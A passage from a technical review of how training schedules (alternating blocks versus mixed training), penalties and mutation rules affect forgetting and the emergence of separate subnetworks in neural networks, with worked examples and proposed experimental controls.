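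Lee and colleagues measured the similarity of two teachers by the cosine between their input weights, and switched the student from one teacher to the other after a million steps. Forgetting was worst at intermediate cosines. With a cosine of 0, the student kept its performance on the first teacher's task for a while before it declined. With a cosine of 1, it forgot quickly at first but then largely recovered. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can more easily dedicate units to different teachers when the teachers are unrelated. If so, moderately similar tasks are a poor choice for studying separation, even though they are the natural choice for studying transfer.

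Which tasks appear to cause the least forgetting can also depend on when forgetting is measured. In larger networks, Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of the teachers' features separately from the similarity of their output weights. Peak forgetting was lowest when the teachers had unrelated features but identical output weights, while forgetting at the end of training was lowest when both were identical.

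Contradictory tasks can still cause forgetting. In the fixed-feature model, the ship and aeroplane tasks are close to the worst case because their features overlap completely and their answers conflict. Judging how similar two tasks are requires comparing both their inputs and their answers, and category names are a poor guide to either.

### The drop just after a switch

Testing only at the end of each block can hide forgetting. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step and found that accuracy on old tasks often fell sharply just after a switch and then partly recovered. This pattern, which they called the stability gap, appeared even with methods intended to prevent forgetting, including experience replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later batches.

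In one experiment, De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on 100 image categories, split into 20 tasks. At the end, its average accuracy across all tasks was 32.9%. They also recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier task after the network had learned it. These minimums averaged 0.5% when they tested after every training step, but 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 steps, because the less frequent tests missed many of the lowest points.

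The gap between final and minimum accuracy grows as tasks become less similar. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits at three successive angles. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10° to 80°, the final average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points, but the minimum accuracy on old tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

This happens because the network has nearly minimised its loss on the old task by the end of a block, so replayed examples produce almost no gradient at the switch. The new task's gradient determines the first few steps and moves the weights away from the old solution. The old task's gradient becomes large enough to pull the weights back only after they have moved.

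The two-weight model from the previous section shows the same thing. Task A requires *w*₁ = 1, task B requires *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2, and (1, 1) solves both. After a block of A from zero, the weights are (1, 0). Training then continues on both tasks together, with squared-error losses and a learning rate of 0.1. Task A is already solved, so the first step follows only B's gradient, which increases both weights. *w*₁ peaks at about 1.29 after eight steps and is back within 0.01 of 1 after 100. Someone who tested task A only after those 100 steps would see no sign that the network had lost it.

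In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) found that real networks lose accuracy on an old task when a new one is added, even if they keep training on all the earlier data. They added five image tasks one at a time, and accuracy on the first task fell severely at each addition. The training loss already included every task added so far, so a better loss could not have prevented the drop. They attribute it to the path that gradient descent takes towards the joint solution.

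According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), researchers later found the drop in language models during continued pretraining, and even when all the tasks came from the same distribution. A drop alone is therefore weak evidence that two tasks conflict.

Hess and colleagues note that fully separate subnetworks would show no gap. If a network has a task cue or separate heads, its accuracy on ships should stay level through the first steps of an aeroplane block. An experimenter should test both tasks at every step for at least the first hundred or so steps after a switch. A level curve is better evidence of separation than good accuracy at the end of the block, especially if the training includes replay. But very similar tasks also produce small drops, so checking the curve doesn't replace a removal test.

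### Recovery before the task returns

When many tasks repeat in a fixed order, a network's performance on a task can improve before it sees that task again. Yang, Jones and colleagues found this in language models in *Reawakening knowledge* (2024). They fine-tuned a pretrained model with one billion weights on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten gradient steps on each article and going through the sequence five times.

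During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose as expected until about the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten, although each batch had contained only one article. When the researchers shuffled the order of the other articles on each pass, the loss kept rising until then.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect with a recovery score, which is the fall in loss before an article returns divided by the earlier rise in loss from forgetting. For example, if the loss is 1.0 just after training on an article, peaks at 3.0 and is 1.8 just before the article returns, the score is (3.0 − 1.8)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 0.6. Scores were much higher in models with 410 million weights than in models with 160 million. Taking more gradient steps per article generally raised scores too, and the effect also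 appeared in some image classifiers. In the one-billion-weight model, the effect lowered the average loss on the upcoming article from 1.51 in shuffled order to 1.03 in fixed order.

Yang and colleagues found evidence that this happens because the network comes to represent neighbouring articles similarly, rather than because a dormant subnetwork reactivates on schedule. Training on an article helped with the one before it almost as much as the one after it, so the model wasn't simply learning what comes next.

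They reproduced the effect in a small model without any language. Each task *i* has an input *x*ᵢ, which a slowly changing matrix P turns into a point P*x*ᵢ. A fast-changing vector *w* has to match that point. In the simplest version, training on task *i* repeats two updates:

P ← P − α(P*x*ᵢ − *w*)*x*ᵢᵀ

*w* ← P*x*ᵢ

When task *i* begins, *w* is still at the previous task's point. The first update therefore moves the point for task *i* towards the previous one, and the second moves *w* to the new point for task *i*. After many passes, the points form a ring in the order of the tasks. During each cycle, *w* moves away from the first task's point for half the ring and back towards it for the other half, so the loss on that task rises and then falls. The language models' final-layer weights followed a similar loop, completing one turn per pass, and the loop slowly tightened towards a solution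 for all the articles.

Every task in the small model uses both P and *w*, so recovery before a task returns is compatible with complete sharing. One control is to shuffle the order of the tasks and see whether the early recovery disappears. This matters for rotations of several tasks. With only two, B comes both right after A and right before it, with no other tasks in between. The shortest cycle that Yang and colleagues tested had ten articles.

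### When the network learns everything more slowly

Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn any task, old or new. On a performance curve, the peaks at the ends of blocks get lower as training goes on, or the network takes longer to reach them.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that deep networks trained with standard methods gradually got worse at learning in long sequences of image tasks, and in reinforcement learning, until they did no better than a shallow network. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), used a sequence of thousands of tasks based on the ImageNet photo collection. It proposed continual backpropagation, which combines gradient descent with repeatedly resetting selected parts of the network to new starting values.

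A network that learns slowly can appear to remember well. In the one-weight model from the previous section, with ten-step blocks, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the weight's swing in each direction from 0.48 to 0.05. The loss curves for both tasks flatten, as they would if the network had stopped forgetting, but the loss on the current task at the end of its block rises from 0.13 to 0.45. A network that changes less at each switch has specialised only if it also performs both tasks well.

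To check for loss of plasticity, an experimenter can train the alternating network and a newly initialised one on the same unfamiliar task. If the new network learns faster, the alternating network has probably lost plasticity. Resetting parts of the alternating network might restore plasticity, but units used only for ships may look useless during a long aeroplane block, and resetting them would destroy the specialisation that the experiment is meant to find.

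### An agent that switches between two keys

A small reinforcement-learning experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret a performance curve from alternating tasks. An agent learned to pick up keys in a four-by-four grid. Each episode contained one blue key, one purple key, one key of another colour, and a moving obstacle. In blue blocks, the blue key earned a reward close to 1, slightly less if the agent was slow, and the other keys earned 0.1. Purple blocks swapped the rewards for the blue and purple keys. Hitting the obstacle gave a reward of −1. The episode ended when the agent picked up any key or hit the obstacle.

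The reward scheme changed every 15 rollouts. In each rollout, the agent collected experience for 512 steps in each of 32 copies of the grid before its weights changed, so each block of 15 rollouts covered nearly 250,000 steps. The agent chose actions using a four-layer network with 128 units per hidden layer.

After an initial learning period, the average return on both colours usually peaked between 0.9 and 0.95 at the end of the relevant block. When a colour came back after a block of the other colour, its return started low and climbed again. This pattern appeared in all ten random seeds, although performance sometimes collapsed for a few blocks. At the start of training, the agent needed more than 15 rollouts to reach about 0.9 on either colour, so later blocks were building on earlier learning that had survived.

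The experimenter suggested that the agent had a modular representation of its goal, which weight updates could change without disturbing the rest of the network. That is plausible, but most of what the agent has to learn is the same in both blocks. It must move around the grid, avoid the obstacle, recognise colours and pick up a key. A network could keep those abilities and relearn only which colour to prefer, even if that preference were spread across every layer.

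The depth of the valleys would give some indication of how the purple block had changed the agent's preference. If we ignore collisions and delays, an agent that kept collecting purple keys in a blue block would earn 0.1, and one that ignored colour would earn (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4 on average. A first return near 0.1 would suggest that the purple block had fully reversed the preference for blue, while one near 0.4 would suggest that it had mostly erased any colour preference.

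Neither result would locate the goal in the network, and neither would a removal test on a single saved copy. The agent receives no cue about the current reward scheme, and at the end of a blue block it collects blue keys. It already collects few purple keys at that point, so a removal could not reduce that number much.

Transplanting weights would be more informative. The experimenter could save the network after a blue block and again after the next purple block, then copy a small set of weights from the purple version into the blue one. If the goal is modular, the altered agent should collect purple keys and still avoid the obstacle. The experimenter planned a transplant of this kind, and also planned to edit the weights so that the agent would seek a colour it had never been trained to collect.

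Copying all the weights would work trivially, so the experimenter should measure how few are enough. As with removal tests, the experimenter should choose the weights using one pair of saved networks, test the same positions on a pair saved several cycles later, and compare the result with random sets of the same size. The reverse transplant, from blue to purple, should work too.

Even a successful transplant would show a shared network with a small replaceable goal, not a separate subnetwork for each colour. Testing for separate subnetworks by removing parts of the network would require an agent that receives a cue for the current colour and can pursue either goal with the same weights.

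### People often learn better from blocks

Human learning gives one reason to expect blocked training to help. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) asked people to sort pictures of trees by trial and error. The trees varied in leafiness and number of branches. There were two contexts, shown as different gardens, and only leafiness mattered in one and only branching in the other.

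In a study by Flesch and colleagues, some people practised one rule for classifying trees for a long period and then the other, while others practised both in random order. The people who trained in blocks did better on a final test that mixed the rules, even though the test resembled the other group's practice. Neural networks did not benefit from blocked training, which caused interference in their deeper layers. The interference was smaller when the networks first learned a good general representation of the trees without labels.

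In 2022, Flesch and colleagues reanalysed the errors in the human data and found that people who had trained in blocks knew each rule's boundary more accurately and were less influenced by the irrelevant feature. These people seem to have kept the two rules separate in their behaviour, but the errors don't show whether different neurons were responsible.

The advantage of blocked training also appears with other materials. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people read 200 short stories and predicted what would happen next. They were not told that the location at the start of each story determined which pattern it followed. Blocked training helped people learn the patterns. It caused interference in models that did not represent the patterns separately, but these models did nearly perfectly with interleaved training.

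Blocks don't always help people, though. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, both people and networks did poorly on a single XOR task, which required combining two features, when it came in blocks. Blocking seems to help when the material consists of separate rules and to hurt when the learner needs to see how the parts relate. The human results therefore support choosing clearly separate tasks, but they don't suggest that gradient descent will learn to separate them from the training order alone.

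### Sequential training in language models

Large pretrained models can still forget, even though they begin with many useful features. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) trained an image-and-text model with seven billion weights on two tasks in succession. In the first, the model was given an image of a tower of blocks with a stray block beside it and had to output the horizontal distance that would bring the stray block over the tower. In the second, it had to classify a tower as stable or unstable. Each training phase lasted 10,000 steps.

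One study compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers, with reinforcement learning, which has the model produce its own answers and rewards the better ones. The supervised model quickly forgot the first task while training on the second, but the reinforcement-learning model could still do both. A supervised model trained on both tasks together also did reasonably well on both, so the first supervised model forgot because it had trained on the tasks one after the other.

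The supervised model forgot even though the prompts and pictures identified the task. In Chen's experiments, by contrast, a cue in the prompt had almost eliminated the effect of order.

The reinforcement-learning method may have forgotten less because it changed the model less once it had learned the second task. For each picture, it generated 16 answers and compared each answer's reward with the group's average:

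advantage = (reward − average reward)/standard deviation of the rewards

If all 16 answers about a picture earn the same reward, none is better than average, so the reward for that picture doesn't change the weights. Supervised training, by contrast, keeps adjusting the model until it assigns the given text a probability of 1. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their comparison used one model, one order of tasks and a single switch, so it shows that the training method can matter, but not what repeated alternation would do.

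A drop in average score can come from a formatting problem rather than the loss of a skill. After training on the second task, the reinforcement-learning model often answered the first one in the wrong format, which the scoring penalised heavily. When the researchers counted only answers in a valid format, the model still solved the first task perfectly.

Knowing the answer format can also make a model seem to have retained more than it has. In another experiment, the researchers took models that had learned to centre the top block of a tower and briefly trained them to judge stability. The supervised versions passed the chance level within five steps, while the original model needed 25 to reach it. Part of this head start came from already knowing how to format an answer. Part was probably a real advantage in judging stability, because after 100 steps the original model formatted every answer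 correctly but was still less accurate. Relearning curves for language models should therefore show the share of valid answers and the accuracy of those answers separately.

A more direct question is whether successive tasks change the same weights, and Yang and colleagues' experiments with news articles provide some evidence. After training a 410-million-weight model on 25 articles in four passes, they calculated each article's gradient in one attention layer. Most pairs of gradients had a positive cosine. Training on one article also lowered the loss on its neighbours in the sequence. With each pass, the model's internal activity for an article changed less during training on other articles, so forgetting shrank while the articles still shared weights.

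The same measurement would be easy to add to an alternation experiment. Subtracting the weights at the start of a block from those at the end gives the change made during that block. If the 10% of weights that changed most in an A block and the 10% that changed most in a B block were independent random choices, 10% of the first group would also be in the second. A higher overlap suggests sharing, but some layers may change more than others on every task, so the experimenter should compare weights within each layer. The cosine between the two changes shows whether the blocks moved the weights in similar or opposite directions.

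Counting changed weights is less informative with low-rank adapters, which Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used. An adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to a layer's weights, and that product usually alters almost every weight at least slightly. Overlap also doesn't prove interference, because a network can share weights between two tasks without forgetting if the tasks' inputs use those weights in different combinations. Ramasesh and colleagues constructed a case in which the last layer's weights changed substantially during the second task, but the first task's outputs stayed constant because the two tasks used perpendicular features.

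## Running the comparison: the same tasks trained together

A network trained on alternating tasks may pass the removal test, with one group of units that matters for ships and another that matters for aeroplanes. But the tasks, the task cue or the type of unit could produce the same groups whatever the order of training, so the minimum protocol includes a network given mixed training. If that network forms the same groups, alternation did not cause them.

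This is a real possibility, because networks often develop specialised groups of units under mixed training.

### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

In 2019, neuroscientists trained a recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments. Some tasks required the network to respond in the direction of a stimulus ("Go") or in the opposite direction ("Anti"). Others required it to compare two stimuli, remember one or decide whether two matched. Of the network's 85 inputs, 20 were used only to indicate the current task. The tasks came in random order, and each batch of 64 trials contained a single task.

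To see which tasks a unit contributed to, the researchers calculated its task variance, which is how much its activity varies between the stimuli of one task. A unit that the cue switches on but that responds equally to every stimulus has a task variance of zero. This is useful because in any network with a cue, the activity of some units will differ between tasks only because the cue does.

The researchers grouped units with similar task variances and found about 15 clusters. Removing one cluster mainly harmed the Anti tasks, and removing either of two others harmed decisions about one of the two types of stimulus. The clusters therefore matched processes that several tasks shared, rather than whole tasks.

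Two of the tasks presented both types of stimulus together, and the cue determined which type to ignore. For these, the researchers compared each unit's task variances, V_A and V_B:

(V_A − V_B)/(V_A + V_B)

A unit with variances of 0.09 and 0.01 scores 0.8, so it works mainly on task A. The scores formed three peaks, one near each end and one in the middle. Removing the units specialised for one task made the network fail that task but left the others intact. Removing the middle group impaired all the decision tasks. The cue for each task silenced the other task's group through strong negative weights. Training on the tasks in random order thus produced two separable groups that fed a shared third one, much like the arrangement Kashtan and Alon obtained by alternating goals.

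The researchers then trained 256 networks with different designs. The type of unit affected clustering most. Among networks that learned all the tasks, over 80% of those whose units had no upper limit on their activity formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those whose units levelled off formed only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed. A comparison between alternating and mixed training must therefore use the same type of unit in both networks.

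The same project also trained networks on seven tasks in sequence, using tasks simplified for this purpose. Some of these networks had a penalty for changing weights that had been important for earlier tasks. With the penalty, most units contributed about equally to the two tasks with conflicting cues, and the peaks at the ends nearly disappeared.

The restriction on the weights is a more likely cause of the mixed units than sequential training. Those two tasks shared a block and appeared in random order within it, both with and without the penalty, and networks in which only some of the weights could change also had mostly mixed units. The experiment also provides little evidence about alternating training, because no block was repeated.

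### Parts that several tasks reuse

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied what such clusters compute. They trained similar networks on 15 tasks with a cue and looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay constant while the input does. To remember a direction, for example, a network formed a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. Its activity settled at the point for that direction and stayed there after the stimulus disappeared. Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable structure like this a dynamical motif.

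Researchers tested whether two tasks shared a motif by gradually changing the cue from one task's value to the other's and following the fixed points. If the points moved smoothly, the tasks probably shared them, but if the relevant point jumped, the tasks probably had separate ones, although a different path between the cues might still have connected them. The network used the same ring to remember a direction whether it later had to respond towards the stimulus or away from it. It used different fixed points to respond immediately towards a stimulus and to respond in the opposite direction after a delay.

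Removing a cluster disabled its motif. Removing one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. These networks had separable subnetworks for sub-problems, but no task had a subnetwork to itself.

A shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing, because networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still reused motifs. In networks of tanh units, the clusters were again present only as combinations of units. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar mixture in networks trained on five tasks. Every network had one cluster active in all the tasks and others that specialised in one or two.

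Mixed training also produced the quick adaptation that researchers hope to get from modularly varying goals. Driscoll and colleagues left out one task, trained a network on the other 14, and then trained only the weights from a new cue input. The network learned the missing task without changing any weights that the old tasks used. Pretraining on just two tasks that contained the necessary motifs worked about as well. If an alternating network quickly learns a new combination of sub-problems, the experimenter should therefore check whether a mixed network does too.

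### Faces, people and objects

Specialised groups also form in image networks. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) found in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* that networks trained on both faces and objects separated the processing of the two, with no built-in division. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees. These tasks hardly need a cue, because the picture usually shows whether the task is to recognise a face or an object.

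Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025), in *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space*, found much more sharing. They trained large pretrained image models on four tasks: recognising objects, people from their whole bodies, faces in high-quality pictures, and faces in low-quality pictures. Each update summed the gradients from several tasks.

In EVA-02, the model Metz and colleagues analysed, a linear classifier could tell which task a picture came from with 99.9% accuracy. The classifier did equally well on the model before the new training, so its accuracy doesn't show that the training separated the tasks. The tasks also used many of the same features. When Metz and colleagues kept only the 100 directions in which the model's outputs varied most for one task, performance on the other tasks fell by less than 0.02 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. A set of 100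 random directions would be a useful control, because it would also preserve the distances between points fairly well.

The two results are compatible. Dobs and colleagues looked for separation inside networks, while Metz and colleagues examined the final output of models that already had many useful features. Tasks could use different units in the middle of a network and still share directions at its output.

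### When mixed training gives separate units

A small example shows that the tasks and the cue don't determine the structure by themselves. Let *x* be 1 for a ship and −1 for an aeroplane, and let the cue *c* be 1 in the ship task and −1 in the aeroplane task. The right output is *xc*, where 1 means "yes" and −1 means "no". Two networks, each with two hidden units, get every answer right:

Network 1: max(0, *x* + *c*) + max(0, −*x* − *c*) − 1

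Network 2: 1 − 2 max(0, *x* + *c* + 1) + 3 max(0, *x* + *c*)

In Network 1, the first unit is active only for ships in the ship task, and the second only for aeroplanes in the aeroplane task. Removing either unit harms only its own task. In Network 2, removing the first unit makes the network answer "yes" every time, which is wrong half the time in both tasks.

Network 1 has smaller weights than Network 2. When each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled to be as small as possible without changing the output, the squares of all the weights, excluding the constants, add up to about 5.7 in Network 1 and 14.1 in Network 2. Training that favours small weights therefore favours Network 1, the separable network, whatever the order of the tasks.

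When the tasks can use the same feature, a preference for small weights favours sharing. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, studied networks with a separate output for each task. Let *m* be a unit's strength for one task, meaning the size of its incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. Under joint training, finding the smallest weights that fit both tasks amounts to minimising

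Σ √(*m*_A² + *m*_B²)

where the sum is over the hidden units. If both tasks need the same feature, at strengths 3 and 4, one shared unit costs 5 and two separate units cost 7. If they need different features, sharing saves nothing. Lippl and Lindsey use this penalty as an approximation to gradient descent from small starting weights.

They also derived a penalty on feature use in a simple linear model trained on one task and then another, with new output weights for the second task. If those weights start at 0.1, the penalty for using a feature at strength 1 is about nine times as large when the first task didn't use it as when the first task used it at strength 1. Under joint training, the ratio is only 2.4. In this model, then, switching tasks favors reusing features over learning separate ones more strongly than joint training does. But the result covers only one switch and doesn't address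 whether the network can still do the first task.

The form of the input also matters. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, trained networks on yes-or-no questions whose answers depended on the context. The inputs typically described three relevant features, four irrelevant ones and which of two contexts applied. Each feature had its own direction in the low-dimensional inputs, while the high-dimensional inputs represented particular combinations of features, such as "green and square".

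Separate groups of units formed for the two contexts mainly when inputs were low-dimensional. With high-dimensional inputs, the contexts either used perpendicular combinations of the same units or showed no such structure, depending on how many questions the network learned. A likely reason is that a high-dimensional input already contains the combinations of context and features that the output layer needs. With a low-dimensional input, the hidden units have to create these combinations, and units that the cue can switch off are an efficient way to do so. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) still limits its finding of separate groups to low-dimensional inputs.

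Conflict between the contexts matters here. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that networks learning several tasks whose rules don't depend on context tend to form a common description of the input, which also helps with new tasks. Training on ships and aeroplanes with a cue is therefore more likely to produce separate units than training on two unrelated questions about the same picture.

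The combinations of values in the data can also determine whether separate units form. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) presents a theory in which this depends on whether one variable limits the range of another. Suppose two variables run from −1 to 1, units can't have negative activity, and training penalizes activity. Separate units for the two variables each need a baseline of 1, or 2 in total. A unit that adds the variables also needs a baseline of 2 if both can be −1 at once, but only 1 if their sum never falls below −1. Missing combinations can therefore favor mixing by lowering the baseline it needs. An experimenter who wants separate units for two digits should include every pair of digits in the data.

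Finally, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, found that the variance of the starting weights determined how networks represented two tasks with a context cue. Small starting weights led to "rich" learning, which reshapes the hidden layers to suit the tasks, while large ones led to "lazy" learning, which leaves the hidden layers much the same for any task. Flesch and colleagues also found that after rich learning, image networks represented the tasks along perpendicular directions in the middle layers but parallel ones in the deep layers. A comparison of two schedules should therefore examine the same layers in both networks.

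### Separating the schedule from the cue

Most multi-task experiments supply a cue, and most experiments on alternation withhold one. Comparing their results changes two things at once:

| | With a cue | Without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating training | Needed for the comparison | The retina and CIFAR-10 experiments |
| Mixed training | The 20-task and 15-task networks | Needed for the comparison |

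Differences within a column are due to the schedule, and differences within a row are due to the cue. In the 20-task network, the cue clearly contributed to the separation, because its negative weights silenced one group of units at a time.

*Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* raises a related objection to much earlier modelling. If a network receives an unambiguous context signal, or has built-in units for context, researchers can't tell whether it would have discovered the context from experience. Researchers studying that question have a good reason to withhold the signal, but should do so under both schedules.

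With contradictory tasks, the mixed network can't perform well without a cue, so its structure is a poor comparison. The experimenter can instead give each task its own output unit and calculate the loss only on the current task's output, so the hidden units still receive no cue. Separate outputs encourage some separation on their own, but they do so under both schedules.

A network may also ignore the cue it receives. In the 20-task experiment, the researchers had to present two context-dependent tasks five times as often as the others. Otherwise, the network combined both types of stimulus regardless of the cue and still reached about 75% accuracy. A simple check is to keep the picture fixed and change only the cue. If the answer never changes when it should, the network isn't using the cue.

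### A procedure for the comparison

As in the minimum protocol, both networks need the same examples, cue, outputs and number of steps, and the experimenter should use several seeds. These further steps help to ensure that only the order of training differs:

1. Prepare one set of batches, each containing a single task, with the same number of examples per task. Give them to one network in alternating blocks and to the other in random order. Putting both tasks in every batch would add a second difference, because joint steps and successive steps differ slightly in whether they favour agreement between the tasks' gradients.

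2. Start each pair of networks from the same weights. Try several learning rates under each schedule, since the best rate for one may be a bad choice for the other.

3. Match the final performance. If the mixed network performs better, also compare the alternating network with an earlier saved copy of the mixed one that performs equally well. A short phase of mixed training at the end could bring the two networks level, but it might create or erase structure, so measure separation before it as well.

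4. Use the same measure on both networks, whether that is removing units or learning weight masks. For a removal test, choose groups of the same size by the same method, and subtract the extra loss on the other task from the extra loss on the group's own task. In the earlier invented example, removing Group 1 raised the loss by 0.55 on ships and 0.02 on aeroplanes, a difference of 0.53. If the mixed networks averaged 0.50, alternation would account for only 0.03.

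5. Include several switching intervals. A one-step interval should give nearly the same result as random order. If alternation is responsible for the separation, the difference should change as the blocks get longer.

If damage is equally selective under both schedules, the cause is something the networks share. If only the mixed network forms separate subnetworks, alternation has prevented or destroyed the separation. If neither network does, the tasks or the network's design may need to change before the schedule can matter.

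### Experiments that have used both schedules

Several experiments have compared separate blocks with mixed training, though few looked for subnetworks:

| Experiment | Separate blocks | Information about the task | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCloskey and Cohen, word lists | One list, then the other | Cue | Accuracy |
| Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, sorting pictures | One long block per task | Cue | Which rule the network applied |
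| Models of story learning | Blocks of stories | Location in the story | Predictions |
| Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, block towers | One task, then the other | Prompt and picture | Accuracy |
| The 20-task project | Each block once | Cue | Performance and task variance |
| Metz and colleagues | Pretraining, then people only | Picture | Accuracy on objects |

Metz and colleagues tested EVA-02 on a difficult set of object photographs. It scored 85.8% before the new training and 85.4% after one version of the mixed training, but training only on pictures of people caused a large drop. Accuracy has received most of the attention because results like these are useful for avoiding forgetting. However, they don't show whether the order of training changed how the model divided its units between tasks.

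None of these experiments trained one network on repeatedly alternating tasks and another on mixed tasks, then removed units from both to compare them. The 20-task network would be a convenient place to start because its code is public, its tasks share sub-problems, and the clusters that form when the tasks are trained in random order are already known. An experimenter could keep the network and the cue as they are, sort the batches by task into repeating blocks, and remove the resulting clusters one at a time.

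## Adding penalties on connections or activity

A penalty on connections or activity that discourages mixing could produce separate subnetworks even if the tasks never change. If so, an experimenter would have to show what alternating the tasks adds.

### Evolving networks under a connection cost

Clune and colleagues tested this idea in 2013 with the retina task. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on the fixed goal "left AND right". Selection depended only on performance in one condition, and also favoured networks with a low connection cost in the other. They defined this cost as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. It was considered in only about a quarter of selection decisions, so performance remained more important.

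| Median or share of runs | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation tests started from networks that already performed perfectly, so differences in starting performance can't explain why some adapted more slowly. But the penalized networks also had fewer units and connections, and the penalty still applied after the goal changed, so modularity may not account for the whole difference in speed.

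To see why selecting for performance alone had not produced modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection penalty and modularity. Throughout the range, they found networks that performed perfectly, so this selection did not favor modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection penalties were highly modular.

The result did not depend on the layout of the retina. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length also worked, and Q was still 0.35 when the input positions were shuffled. However, the penalty also raised Q, though by less, on a task that could not be divided, in which the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Some of the rise in Q therefore evidently comes from having few connections and not from a division of labour.

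Combining the connection cost with varying goals raised modularity further. With a fixed goal, the connection cost produced about as much modularity as varying goals alone did at their best, and more than they did when the goal changed slowly. In these simulations, alternation helped but wasn't necessary for modularity.

### Mutations that add and mutations that multiply

Evolution can produce separate parts even without a penalty or a change of goal, if mutations take the right form. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a connection strength with mutations that multiply it by a random number.

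Their simplest example has two strengths, *x* and *y*, and the goal *x* + *y* = 1. Populations with additive mutations spread out along the line of solutions. Populations with multiplicative mutations gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one strength is almost zero. A weak connection tends to stay weak because multiplicative mutations change it very little. Halving a strength of 0.8 changes it by 0.4, but halving 0.01 changes it by only 0.005.

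They then evolved two layers of connections, A and B, whose product had to equal a goal matrix. When the goal matrix made each output depend on a single input, multiplicative mutations produced layers with one connection per unit. Additive mutations met the goal equally well, but their layers mixed the inputs and then unmixed them. The inputs stayed separate under additive mutations only when connection strengths couldn't be negative, because positive connections can't cancel one another, so every unwanted path has to disappear.

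Removing connections more often is not enough by itself to produce modules. Clune and colleagues tried mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them, without a connection cost, and the networks neither had fewer connections nor formed modules. This may be because a lost connection could return at full strength in their simulations. With a connection cost, modules still formed when they switched to real-valued weights with additive mutations, so a connection cost can work without the multiplicative rule.

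An ordinary gradient step resembles the additive rule because it subtracts a number that isn't scaled by the weight's size. In the *x* + *y* example, as in the earlier two-weight model, it changes both weights equally. Weights that start at (0.3, 0.1) therefore stop at (0.6, 0.4). They don't then drift along the line, as they did under additive mutations.

*Powerpropagation* (2021) describes a way to make gradient steps more multiplicative. It trains a parameter φ and uses φ|φ|^(α−1) as the weight, so small weights receive smaller updates. With α = 2 and small steps, the same starting weights would end near (0.75, 0.25), so the larger weight gains more but the smaller one doesn't vanish. In the evolutionary simulations, weights came close to zero only with both multiplication and random variation.

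Gradient descent on small batches is noisy, and the amount of noise depends on the weights. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) analysed a model that uses the squares of its trained weights. Gradient descent reached the sparse solution when they added noise to the labels, but reached dense solutions when they added the same amount of Gaussian noise to every weight or added no noise. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) likewise argues that noisy gradients draw networks towards simpler subnetworks.

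Multiple layers also complicate the comparison. If a path through two layers has weights *a* and *b*, its strength is *ab*, and a small gradient step changes that strength in proportion to *a*² + *b*². Weak paths therefore change slowly, even though each weight's update is additive.

So we can't assume that the result from multiplicative mutations carries over to gradient descent, though parts of it may. Results that hold with additive mutations, including the one for the connection cost, have one less obstacle to carrying over. Using the connection cost with gradient descent would still require turning it into a penalty with a useful gradient.

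### Connection costs under gradient descent

The number of connections has no useful gradient, because changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count the same. The usual substitute is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) came closer to the evolutionary version by giving every unit a position and multiplying each absolute weight by the length of its connection.

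Liu and colleagues trained one network to calculate two formulas with no inputs in common. With an L1 penalty alone, it became sparse but not modular. Adding the length penalty helped, but gradient descent could get stuck with long connections still in place, because gradually moving a unit's function elsewhere makes the network worse along the way. They therefore also swapped pairs of units within a layer whenever that shortened the connections. These swaps don't change the network's output. With both the length penalty and the swaps, the network split into two parallel parts, and its loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074.

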